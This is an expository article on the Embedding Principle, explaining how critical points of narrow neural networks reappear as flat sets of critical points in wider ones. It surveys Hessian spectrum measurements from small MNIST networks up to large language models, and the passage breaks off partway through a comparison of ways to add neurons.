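# Degenerate critical points and the Embedding Principle: how the minima of small neural networks shape the training of larger ones

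## Critical points, flat directions and the question in dispute

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the function fits a set of examples, and the training loss measures how far its outputs are from those examples. A critical point is a setting of the parameters at which the loss has zero slope in every direction, so a training method that steps downhill has no slope to follow there. In *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved that every critical point of a small network reappears in the loss of any wider network of the same depth, usually as part of a flat set of critical points. They named this the Embedding Principle. Researchers disagree about how these inherited points affect the training of large networks.

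### A two-layer network and how it trains

The simplest network that shows the effect has a single layer of hidden neurons between input and output:

f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j·x), summed over the neurons j = 1, …, m.

The input x is a list of numbers. Neuron j computes a weighted sum of them using its input weights w_j, passes the result through a fixed curve σ, the activation function, and multiplies by its output weight a_j. The number of neurons m is the width. The two activation functions that recur below are tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, and ReLU, which returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network is called "two-layer" because it has two layers of weights.

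For N training examples, each an input x_k with a target y_k, the squared-error loss is

L(θ) = (1/2N) Σ (f(x_k) − y_k)²,

where θ stands for all the parameters together. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, use a more general form, the average of any smooth penalty that is zero only when output and target agree.

The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) with a small step size η. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, where the parameters follow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) and the loss never rises. Most theory about embedding concerns gradient flow because it is easier to analyze. Practitioners usually estimate the gradient from random batches of examples, or use a variant such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

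### Minima, saddles and curvature

At a local minimum no nearby setting has a lower loss, and at a global minimum no setting anywhere does. At a saddle the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Local maxima hardly matter here, because they occur only where the loss is constant in the surrounding region. Ding, Li and Sun (2026) prove this in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* and extend the argument to other widths, depths and convex losses. For a two-layer network, the reason is that the loss is a convex function of the output weights when the input weights are fixed, and a convex function has no peak.

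The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, does most of the work of telling minima from saddles. Its eigenvectors are the directions v for which Hv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along v. From a critical point, a short step of length s along v changes the loss by about ½λs². A negative eigenvalue therefore reveals a way down. A zero eigenvalue leaves the matter to higher derivatives. Four functions of two variables, each with a critical point at the origin, cover the cases:

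| Function | Eigenvalues at the origin | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2 and 2 | ordinary minimum |
| x² | 2 and 0 | one of a line of minima |
| x² − y² | 2 and −2 | strict saddle |
| x² − y⁴ | 2 and 0 | saddle, but not strict |

A critical point is degenerate if its Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue, and the number of zero eigenvalues is its degree of degeneracy. A saddle is strict if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. The functions x² and x² − y⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, but the first has a minimum there and the second has a saddle, so the Hessian at a degenerate critical point is not always enough to distinguish a minimum from a saddle.

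A saddle can be both strict and degenerate. For example, x² − y², taken as a function of x, y and z, has Hessian eigenvalues 2, −2 and 0 at the origin, so the origin is a strict saddle and also a degenerate one. *Exploiting Negative Curvature in Deterministic and Stochastic Optimization* (2017) distinguishes the two properties because requiring every eigenvalue to be nonzero is a much stronger condition than requiring one to be negative. Many embedded points are saddles that are both strict and degenerate.

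Strictness has a large effect on how quickly gradient flow leaves a saddle. Starting from y = 0.01, the flow reaches y = 1 after about 2.3 units of time on x² − y², but takes about 1,250 units on x² − y⁴. Starting ten times closer to the saddle raises these times to about 3.5 and 125,000.

Real training runs show a similar contrast. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, trained five-layer networks with no activation function, starting each run near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam left the strict saddles quickly, but near the non-strict ones it typically spent many passes through the data on a plateau, where the loss hardly changed before falling again.

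Such saddles are easy to find in linear networks. With two layers of one weight each, the loss is ½(y − w₂w₁x)². At w₁ = w₂ = 0 the Hessian has eigenvalues xy and −xy, so the saddle is strict whenever x and y are non-zero. With a third weight, the product w₃w₂w₁ has no second-order term at the origin, so the whole Hessian is zero. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) generalizes this: the all-zero setting is a strict saddle with one hidden layer and a non-strict one with more.

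Two well-known guarantees depend on strictness but have different requirements. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) shows that if all saddles of a smooth function are strict, gradient descent from a random start with small enough steps almost surely ends at a local minimum, unless the function falls without bound. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015) bounds the time for stochastic gradient descent, but its definition of strictness also requires every minimum to have only positive Hessian eigenvalues. A line of minima, such as that of f(x, y) = x², violates this condition, and wide networks have many flat sets of minima.

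### The two parts of the Hessian

For squared error, differentiating the loss twice gives a sum of two matrices:

H = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x_k) ∇f(x_k)ᵀ + (1/N) Σ (f(x_k) − y_k) ∇²f(x_k).

The first is the Gauss–Newton part, built from products of first derivatives of the output. Along any direction v it contributes the average of (∇f(x_k)·v)², which is never negative and is zero exactly when moving along v leaves every training output unchanged to first order. Each of the N examples adds at most one independent direction of curvature, so with p parameters and a single output this part has at least p − N zero eigenvalues. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound for several outputs, with N multiplied by the number of outputs.

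The second part of the Hessian, the remaining-error part, is each example's error times the second derivatives of the output. It is zero when the squared error is zero, so a perfect fit has no negative curvature. If the parameters outnumber the examples, that alone makes a perfect fit degenerate. Zhang and colleagues distinguish embedding from this counting argument, because embedded points are degenerate whether or not the network has more parameters than data.

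At a critical point where some error is left, any negative eigenvalue must come from the remaining-error part. Researchers often drop that part because it can become small late in training, a habit that *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) criticises: no other part of the Hessian contains the network's own second derivatives. Ding and colleagues isolate the piece that belongs to the input weights of one neuron. Up to a constant factor it is

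Σ (f(x_k) − y_k) a_j σ″(w_j·x_k) x_k x_kᵀ,

that is, the error times the output weight times the bend of the activation function. They name it the inner Hessian, and it largely decides whether an embedded minimum stays a minimum.

### Changes of parameters that change nothing

Some flat directions exist because different parameters describe the same function.

- Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their weights, leaves the sum f(x) as it was. A network with m distinct neurons thus has m! equivalent settings.
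- In a ReLU network, multiplying w_j by any positive number α and dividing a_j by α also leaves f(x) unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out both this rule and the swap.
- In a tanh network, flipping the signs of w_j and a_j together has no effect.
- When two neurons have equal input weights, only the sum a₁ + a₂ of their output weights matters, so weight can slide from one to the other without limit, even into negative values. A neuron whose output weight is zero likewise leaves its input weights free.

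The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) adds further cases. Adding the same constant to every input of the softmax function, which turns outputs into probabilities, leaves its result unchanged. In the attention layers of language models, one set of weights can be multiplied by an invertible matrix without changing the output if a second set is adjusted to cancel it. ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries outside the usual list. For example, the neuron ReLU(ax + b) computes the zero function both at a = 0, b = 0 and at a = 0, b = −1, but no swap or rescaling turns one setting into the other.

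Only continuous changes produce zero eigenvalues. A swap or a sign flip moves the parameters to a distant copy, so it does not constrain the curvature nearby. Rescaling moves them along a curve of constant loss, and at a critical point the Hessian has eigenvalue zero in the direction of that curve. For example, the minima of the loss ½(aw − 1)² form the curve aw = 1. At a = w = 1 the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve.

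Embedding relies on the freedom of coinciding neurons, which is also continuous. Copying a neuron and dividing its output weight between the original and the copy, in any proportion, leaves the network's function unchanged. This freedom exists only at special settings of the parameters, but it works for any activation function, including tanh, whose ordinary symmetries are all discrete.

### Zero and nearly zero

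An eigenvalue of exactly zero has different causes and effects from a very small one, though the two can look alike on a plot. Near a minimum, gradient flow shrinks the displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by a factor of e^(−λt) over time t. The displacement halves in about 0.7 units of time when λ = 1 and in about 700,000 when λ = 10⁻⁶. To this order of approximation, it does not shrink at all when λ = 0.

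Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, show how exactly flat directions become nearly flat ones. They used a two-layer network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, and varied its activation function continuously from linear to ReLU. When the function is linear, 400 of the 460 eigenvalues at the global minimum are exactly zero. As the bend increases, 20 of them stay at zero because of the rescaling symmetry, and the other 380 grow with the square of the bend. Nearly all of those 380 are still small at ReLU, and none of this flatness requires two neurons to coincide.

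In numerical work, rounding error makes it hard to tell zero eigenvalues from very small ones, so the number counted as zero depends on a threshold. Zhang and colleagues mark a level of 10⁻¹¹ in their plots. Matveev and colleagues keep only directions whose eigenvalue is at least a millionth of the largest. They argue that exact symmetry is too narrow for their purpose, since a direction can have very little effect on a network's behaviour without being redundant.

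ReLU can also make computed second derivatives misleading. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) illustrates this with the average of ReLU(X − w) over a normally distributed X. At w = 0 the second derivative of that average is about 0.4, but standard software returns zero because it differentiates each sample separately and leaves out the contribution of the kink. Some of the flatness that researchers compute for ReLU networks may therefore be absent from the loss averaged over all possible data.

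### Help, hindrance or guide

Researchers disagree about whether a large network's training is helped, hindered or steered if the network contains the critical points of every smaller one. Ding and colleagues lean towards the view that it helps, because widening a network tends to turn poor minima into saddles from which the loss can decrease. Şimşek and colleagues warn that saddles created by coinciding neurons may keep training from reaching a global minimum. Zhang and colleagues also endorse the view that it helps, but suggest that it steers training too, since training that passes close to the critical points of very small networks fits simple functions before complicated ones.

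All three give embedded points a large role, which is open to doubt. Trained networks have almost no curvature in most directions, but embedding is only one possible cause. Kühn and Rosenow attribute most of the small eigenvalues to symmetries that the activation function slightly breaks, while Arjevani attributes them to a nearby, more symmetric version of the learning problem. The existence of an embedded point also does not show that training goes near it, or stays there long enough for it to matter.

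## What curvature measurements of trained networks show

Since 2016, researchers have measured the Hessian's eigenvalues (its spectrum) in networks ranging from 18 parameters to about 120 billion. They have nearly always found that most eigenvalues are close to zero, a few are large and some are negative. The number counted as close to zero depends heavily on the measurement method.

### Measuring a matrix too large to store

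A network with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. At 28 million parameters that is nearly 800 trillion numbers, or about three petabytes. Software can nevertheless multiply the Hessian by any chosen vector v without ever writing the matrix down, because the product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε, for small ε.

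The formula approximates the product by taking the difference of two gradients. Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to compute the product exactly, with about as much computation as a few gradients require.

These products are enough to estimate the whole spectrum, by a procedure called stochastic Lanczos quadrature. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, set it out for machine learning:

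1. Draw a random vector v of length one, called a probe. Its share along each eigenvector u_i is (v·u_i)², which averages 1/p, so a probe samples all the eigenvalues evenly on average.
2. Multiply by H again and again, each time making the new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. This is the Lanczos method, and m products yield m perpendicular vectors.
3. Restrict H to those m directions. The result is an m × m matrix T, small enough for a computer to find its eigenvalues directly.
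4. Let each eigenvalue of T stand for a group of eigenvalues of H. The squared first entry of its eigenvector estimates what share of the total the group makes up.
5. Replace each of the m spikes with a narrow bell curve, and average over several probes. The result is a smoothed density.

With one product, the estimate is a single spike at the average eigenvalue, weighted by the probe. With two products, it is two spikes with the correct average, spread and skew. In general, with m products, the estimate matches the averages of λ, λ² and so on up to λ^(2m−1).

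Ghorbani and colleagues checked the procedure on a network with 15,910 parameters, for which they could also compute every eigenvalue exactly. With 90 products and 10 probes, the area between the estimated and exact smoothed curves was 0.0012, while the area under each curve is 1.

### What the method cannot resolve near zero

The Lanczos method finds the extreme eigenvalues first and the crowded middle last. By a rule of thumb in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026), m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Ninety steps reach about 1/8,000 of the largest eigenvalue, and ten steps only 1/100. Negative eigenvalues roughly halve the effective number of steps, because the method has to resolve both ends of the spectrum before the middle.

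By this rule, if the largest eigenvalue were 10, it would take about a million steps to reach 10⁻¹¹, the level that Zhang and colleagues mark in their plots. Smoothing reduces the resolution further. Ghorbani and colleagues use bell curves with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so eigenvalues of 0, 10⁻⁴ and −10⁻⁴ all end up in the same peak. The height of that peak therefore does not measure the degree of degeneracy.

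Rounding errors also cause the Lanczos vectors to stop being perpendicular after enough steps, and the method then returns "ghost" eigenvalues, which are false extra copies of ones it has already found. Making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones prevents this, but it requires keeping them all in memory, which for 90 steps takes as much space as 90 copies of the network.

### Small networks, 2016 and 2017

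In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) avoided these limits by using networks small enough to calculate the Hessian's eigenvalues exactly. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. After training, the eigenvalues formed a bulk around zero, with a few large positive outliers. Adding hidden neurons only concentrated the bulk more tightly around zero.

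The outliers depended on the data. To show this, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun switched to the simpler task of telling apart two round clusters of points in the plane. They trained five networks with between 18 and 434 parameters, and two eigenvalues stood apart from the bulk in all of them. When they made the clusters wide enough to overlap, the top two eigenvalues grew by more than could be explained by the variation they had measured across 5,000 runs from random starting points.

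Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) tested both dependences separately in a follow-up, *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*. They kept the data fixed at 1,000 MNIST images and widened the hidden layer from 10 to 70 neurons, which increased the number of parameters roughly sevenfold. The upper end of the spectrum kept its shape. They then varied the number of classes from 2 to 50, keeping the architecture fixed except for the output layer. For ReLU networks trained on random batches, the number of eigenvalues above the visible gap matched the number of classes.

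The number of outliers matches the number of classes only loosely, because the count depends on where the cutoff is set. In the same paper's tanh networks, trained by full gradient descent, setting the cutoff at the largest gap gave 2, 2 and 3 outliers for 5, 10 and 20 classes.

Sagun and colleagues also found negative eigenvalues long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably. These were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones, and their share of the total stayed the same as the network widened. Since only the remaining-error part of the Hessian can produce negative curvature, they inferred from the small size of these eigenvalues that this part hardly matters late in training, but measurements on larger networks contradicted that conclusion.

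### Image classifiers with millions of parameters

The networks in the 2017 experiments had thousands of parameters, while ordinary image classifiers of the time had tens of millions. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) extended the measurements to VGG11, a standard image classifier with 28 million parameters, trained on 50,000 images in ten classes. Papyan used one probe and 128 Lanczos steps, and left out the repeated perpendicularity step to save memory. Ghost eigenvalues appeared, but the smoothed density was still a good approximation on test matrices with known spectra.

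The spectrum again had a heap at zero and about ten outliers. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) reports the same structure on several datasets, for the loss on test images as well as on training images. Papyan then measured the two parts of the Hessian separately:

- The outliers appeared in the Gauss–Newton part, at nearly the same positions as in the full Hessian. The remaining-error part had none.
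- Most of the outliers come from differences between classes. Papyan averaged the gradients class by class and built a matrix from the ten averages. Subtracting this matrix from the Gauss–Newton part removed the outliers.
- On the training images, the bulk of the Hessian closely followed the remaining-error part, which supplied most of the bulk's energy. Its spectrum was almost symmetric about zero.

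The balance between the parts also changed during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the Gauss–Newton part grew early, peaked about when the training error stopped falling fast, and then shrank until it was negligible compared with the remaining-error part. This is nearly the opposite of what Sagun and colleagues had assumed. This shift matters for embedding because the inner Hessian belongs to the remaining-error part.

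Negative eigenvalues also sometimes remained, even though Papyan trained for hundreds of passes through the data, chose the initial step size from 100 candidates and lowered it twice.

Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the spectrum throughout training, mostly in ResNets, which are image classifiers with shortcut connections between layers. In a ResNet-32 with 460,000 parameters, large negative eigenvalues dominated at the random starting point and disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of the run. From then on, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero.

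The amount of negative curvature left at the end of training depended on the dataset. Ghorbani and colleagues scaled the eigenvalues so that the two sides of zero could be compared, then summed the squares on each side. On CIFAR-10, the negative side came to 0.025 and the positive side to 0.179. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the sums were much closer, at 0.025 and 0.036. The researchers suspect that the negative eigenvalues in the 2017 experiments were tiny because the datasets were small enough for a network to fit almost perfectly, whereas ImageNet leaves plenty of error and therefore room for negative curvature.

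They also linked outliers to slow training. Gradient descent becomes unstable if its step size exceeds 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Even at that limit, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − 2λ/λ₁. Halving that distance takes about 350 steps in a direction with a thousandth of the top curvature, and about 350,000 in one with a millionth.

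Those slow directions are important. In a trained ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, the eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half of the sum of all eigenvalues' absolute values, because there were hundreds of thousands of them, though each was tiny. Nearly all of the gradient lay along the ten sharpest directions, and it was almost perpendicular to the direction towards the network's final parameters.

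Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread over each batch of examples, largely removed the outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether removing them is why the method speeds up training. They computed the mean and spread over the whole dataset instead of each batch. As expected, training slowed, and the outliers came back. The largest eigenvalue stayed about the same, but its size relative to the rest of the spectrum changed. The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because using whole-dataset statistics also alters the noise in training.

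Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) later refined the description of the bulk in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, which reported that the Hessian eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow simple power laws. On such a curve, the boundary between sharp and flat directions is partly a matter of choice.

### Language models, 2025 and 2026

The largest network with a published spectrum is OpenAI's open-weight language model of about 120 billion parameters. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated its spectral density on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, in pieces of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). They found very large negative eigenvalues. They attribute these to the model not having memorised the text, which leaves directions in which its loss on the text would fall steeply.

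The estimate uses ten Lanczos steps and omits re-orthogonalisation, the repeated step that keeps the Lanczos vectors perpendicular and so suppresses ghost eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev argue that rounding errors do no visible damage in so few steps. *HessFormer* (2025), an earlier study of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, also stopped at ten steps because ghost eigenvalues had appeared in its experiments.

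Even an estimate this coarse is informative about the extreme eigenvalues. In exact arithmetic, a Lanczos estimate never falls outside the true range of the eigenvalues, so a large negative estimate implies a true eigenvalue at least as negative. This inference could fail mainly because the Hessian–vector product is approximate and depends on the choice of ε. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, Granziol and Juarev saw clear outliers for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but no clear separation at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻². For the large model they used 10⁻⁴, the lower end of the range that worked on the smaller one.

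The estimate gives almost no information about flat directions, because ten steps cannot separate eigenvalues below about 1% of the largest. It also uses different data from the training set, which OpenAI has not published, and a model near a critical point of its loss on one set of texts need not be near one on another. Granziol and Juarev call the plot "only indicative".

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WinQ*, took a finer measurement of a smaller model, the language model LLaMA-3-1B, which has about a billion parameters. They measured it while training it to work with weights rounded to very few bits. They used 200 probes of 100 steps each and counted an eigenvalue as zero if it lay between −10⁻³ and 10⁻³. With 3-bit weights, the share of zeros rose from 7% at the start to 41% after 80,000 steps. With 1-bit weights, it reached 63%. Positive and negative eigenvalues had similar shares,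 as they did in the original full-precision model.

The 41% does not conflict with the 99.99% that Ghorbani and colleagues found, because the two groups defined "near zero" differently. The rise during training is hard to interpret because the largest eigenvalues shrank markedly over the same period. If a whole spectrum shrinks, more eigenvalues fall inside a fixed interval even when the spectrum's shape stays the same. The figures cover only the weights in the model's transformer layers, the repeated blocks that make up most of the model. A negative eigenvalue in that part of the Hessian guarantees one in the full Hessian, but the share of near-zero eigenvalues may differ.

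Meterez and colleagues made the most detailed curvature measurement of a language model so far. They trained a transformer with 168 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps with full re-orthogonalisation. The stored vectors took up about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs. The table applies the 1/m² rule to this and the other measurements. The resulting limits are optimistic because they ignore smoothing, negative eigenvalues and rounding.

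| Measurement | Parameters | Lanczos steps | Smallest resolvable eigenvalue, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papyan, VGG11 | 28 million | 128 | 1/16,000 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, ResNet-32 | 460,000 | 90 | 1/8,000 |
| Granziol and Juarev, OpenAI model | 120 billion | 10 | 1/100 |
| Li and colleagues, LLaMA-3-1B | 1 billion | 100 | 1/10,000 |
| Meterez and colleagues, transformer | 168 million | 1,200 | 1/1,400,000 |

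With small and medium batches, Meterez and colleagues often found a group of about 8,192 large eigenvalues, the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Most of this group belonged to the final layer, which assigns a score to each possible next token. The pattern resembles the one in image classifiers, with tokens in place of classes.

Below that group the eigenvalues declined as a power law, λ_i ∝ i^(−α), where i is the eigenvalue's rank from the top. The exponent α was about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton part and 0.65 for the full Hessian. Between rank 100,000 and rank 10 million, the eigenvalues therefore fell by a factor of about 80 for the Gauss–Newton part and 20 for the full Hessian. The decline is gradual, with no gap where the flat directions begin. More than nine-tenths of the model's directions lie beyond rank 10 million, so even this measurement gives little information about how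 many eigenvalues are exactly zero.

The full Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, which were especially large after Meterez and colleagues rescaled the parameters to match the Adam optimiser's step sizes. After this rescaling, with batches of 1,024 sequences, the largest negative eigenvalues far exceeded the positive ones in magnitude. The eigenvectors of these negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in one type of layer, and the researchers suspect that the cause is neurons there that almost never activate. If so, the rescaling itself produces much of the effect, because Adam takes very large steps along parameters whose gradients have been close to zero.

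### Flat for what reason, and at what kind of point

Researchers broadly agree that at the end of training, most directions are nearly flat, a few are sharp, and some have negative curvature. They disagree about how strong the negative curvature is, and its strength seems to vary with the network's remaining error.

The cause of the flatness can't be identified from a plot of the eigenvalues alone, because duplicated neurons, surplus parameters and approximate symmetries all produce the same cluster at zero. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to run experiments that change one at a time, or inspect the eigenvectors and neurons.

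A spectrum also does not show that the network is at a critical point, because the Hessian exists everywhere. A negative eigenvalue indicates a saddle only where the gradient is zero. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun stopped training with a gradient of about 10⁻⁴ in their two-cluster experiments and noted that they had not, strictly speaking, reached a critical point. Li and colleagues found a gradient between a thousandth and a hundredth of the size of the weights, and infer from this that their model is near a saddle. Papyan trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but measured the Hessian of the loss without the penalty. The gradient of that loss is generally not zero at a critical point of the penalised loss.

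Along a flat direction, a small gradient is weak evidence that a minimum is close. If the loss is roughly quadratic along an eigenvector with positive eigenvalue λ, and the gradient along it has size g, the minimum in that direction is g/λ away and the loss there is g²/(2λ) lower. For g = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 1, the distance is 10⁻⁴ and the decrease is negligible. For the same g and λ = 10⁻⁶, the distance is 100 and the decrease is 0.005. Across thousands of such directions, these decreases could add up to a good deal.

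Meterez and colleagues measured this quantity at the end of training, again after rescaling for Adam. For the Gauss–Newton part, the loss that could still be removed along each direction fell slowly with the direction's rank i, roughly as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2). If that trend held across the whole range, the flattest nine-tenths of the directions would contain more than 80% of this removable loss in the quadratic approximation. By that estimate, their network had not converged along its flat directions.

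## How a small network's critical points reappear in a larger network

Copying a hidden neuron and dividing its output weight between the copies does not change the function the network computes. If the gradient was zero before the split, it is also zero afterwards. A critical point of the small network therefore becomes a critical point of the larger one, with the same loss. Zhang and colleagues prove this result, the Embedding Principle, for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below.

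### The proof for a two-layer network

Let e_k be the rate at which the loss on example k changes with the network's output. For squared error, e_k is the error f(x_k) − y_k. By the chain rule, a neuron with input weights w and output weight a has the slopes

∂L/∂a = (1/N) Σ e_k σ(w·x_k),

∂L/∂w = a · (1/N) Σ e_k σ′(w·x_k) x_k.

Now replace this neuron with two copies. Both have input weights w, and their output weights are ca and (1 − c)a, where c can be any number.

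1. Together the copies contribute caσ(w·x) + (1 − c)aσ(w·x) = aσ(w·x), which is what the original contributed. The network's output is the same for every input, so every e_k is the same too.
2. The slope for an output weight depends only on w and the e_k. Each copy's output weight therefore has the same slope as the original's.
3. The slope for the input weights also has the output weight as a factor. The copies' input weights therefore have c times and 1 − c times the original's slope.
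4. The other neurons keep their weights, and the e_k are unchanged, so their slopes stay the same.

If every slope was zero before the split, every slope is zero after it.

For example, take a tanh neuron with w = 0.5 and a = 2, and split it with c = 0.25. The copies have output weights 0.5 and 1.5. For an input of 1, the original outputs 2 tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.924, and the copies output 0.231 and 0.693, which add up to the same number. If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the slopes are:

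| Neuron | Output weight | Slope for the output weight | Slope for the input weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −0.0350 | −0.1192 |
| First copy | 0.5 | −0.0350 | −0.0298 |
| Second copy | 1.5 | −0.0350 | −0.0894 |

These slopes are not zero, so this is not a critical point. The same neuron is at a critical point if the training set instead has inputs 1, 2 and 3 with targets of about 1.075, 1.323 and 1.902. The errors are then about −0.151, 0.200 and −0.091, and they cancel in both sums above. They still cancel after the split, for any c.

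In a deeper network, the chain rule passes error signals backwards from layer to layer. The two copies receive c and 1 − c times the original neuron's signal and pass it down through identical input weights. Together they send the layer below the same signal the original neuron did, so the slopes in that layer and those beneath it do not change.

The proof holds for any data and for any loss and activation functions that have derivatives. ReLU also qualifies if its slope at zero is given a fixed value. The same split therefore works for every data set on which the narrow network is at a critical point.

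### From one point to a flat set

Since c can be any number, one critical point of the narrow network gives infinitely many in the wide one. In the example, c = 0.5 gives output weights 1 and 1, while c = −3 gives −6 and 8. As c varies, the parameters move along a straight line on which a₁ + a₂ = 2 and both input weights are 0.5. Every point on the line is critical and has the same loss, but some may be minima and others saddles.

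Splitting a neuron into K + 1 copies requires K + 1 splitting coefficients that add up to 1, so K of them are free. Splitting K different neurons once each also gives K free coefficients. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that adding K neurons to a network of any depth, in any combination of hidden layers, turns a critical point into a flat K-dimensional set of critical points. The Hessian has at least K zero eigenvalues at each of these points.

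This requires a neuron whose output weights are not all zero. If a = 0, then ca = 0 for every c, and the line shrinks to a single point. The theorem therefore assumes that no layer of the narrow network has only zero weights, so every layer has such a neuron to split.

To test the count, Zhang and colleagues trained a tanh network with two hidden neurons until the absolute values of its slopes summed to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. They then split one neuron equally into two copies, and into three. Each added copy produced one more zero eigenvalue. The same happened with a network trained on Iris, a small data set of flower measurements.

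Merging neurons reverses the construction. If two neurons of a two-layer network have the same input weights at a critical point, merging them into one neuron with output weight a₁ + a₂ does not change the network's function. The slope for the merged neuron's output weight is still zero, and the slope for its input weights is the sum of the two original slopes, which are both zero, so the narrower network is also at a critical point. In a two-layer network with one output, any critical point with two neurons that have the same input weights is therefore an embedded point that splitting can produce, unless their output weights sum to zero.

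### The same result from symmetry

The freedom to swap hidden neurons gives a second proof. Let P be the operation that swaps two neurons' weights, so that L(Pθ) = L(θ) for every setting θ. Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient at the swapped setting is the swapped gradient:

∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ).

If the two neurons are identical, then Pθ = θ, and the equation becomes ∇L(θ) = P∇L(θ). The gradient therefore has equal entries for the two neurons, so a step along it keeps them identical. This means the gradient has no component that leads out of the set of parameter settings where the two neurons are equal.

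Within that set, the wide network behaves like a narrow network in which one neuron has twice the output weight. At a critical point of the narrow network, the loss has no slope within the set. By symmetry, it has no slope out of the set either, so the full gradient is zero.

This argument covers only equal copies, where c = ½. The third step of the first proof extends it to other values of c. The slope for each copy's input weights is its splitting coefficient times a fixed vector. Since the slope is zero at c = ½, the vector must be zero, so the slope is zero for every c.

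The symmetry argument applies to any network with interchangeable parts. In a convolutional network, these parts are the channels, each of which applies its own small filter at every position of an image. Zhang and colleagues outline how the principle extends to these networks, where all the neurons that share a filter must be split together, using the same c.

### Three ways to add a neuron

Fukumizu and Amari studied this result before it was named the Embedding Principle. Their paper, *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2000), covers two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, a single output and one added neuron. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, by Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), extended the analysis to several outputs, any depth, any number of neurons added to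 a layer, and ReLU. Zhang and colleagues (2021) allowed neurons to be added to several layers at once, presented the result as a general principle and connected it with how training proceeds. Şimşek and colleagues (2021) studied the same critical points using the symmetry between neurons.

Both papers by Fukumizu and coauthors compare three ways of adding a neuron without changing the function the network computes. The table gives the results for smooth activation functions such as tanh.

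| Method | New neuron's input weights | New neuron's output weights | Does a zero gradient stay zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication (splitting) | Copied from an existing neuron | A share of that neuron's | Yes, if the share is the same for every output |
| Inactive unit | Chosen so that the neuron always outputs zero | Any | Not in general |
| Cut output weights | Any | Zero | Not in general |

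For two-layer tanh networks, these are essentially the only ways to reproduce a narrow network's function in a wide one, a result that Fukumizu and colleagues credit to Sussmann (1992).

The condition on replication matters only when there are several outputs. Suppose a neuron has output weights 2 and 4, one for each of two outputs. Copies with weights (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 3) take a quarter and three quarters of both weights, so the gradient stays at zero. Copies with weights (2, 0) and (0, 4) also preserve the function, but the gradient is generally no longer zero. At the original critical point, the two outputs' contributions to the gradient for the input weights only had to cancel each other, and now each copy receives just one of them. With ten outputs, adding one neuron therefore gives a ten-dimensional set of settings with the same function, but the guaranteed critical points form only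 a line within it.

The other two methods fail because the new neuron introduces slopes that the narrow network did not have. An inactive tanh neuron has input weights of zero, since tanh(0) = 0. If its output weight is a′, the slope for its input weights is

a′ · (1/N) Σ e_k x_k.

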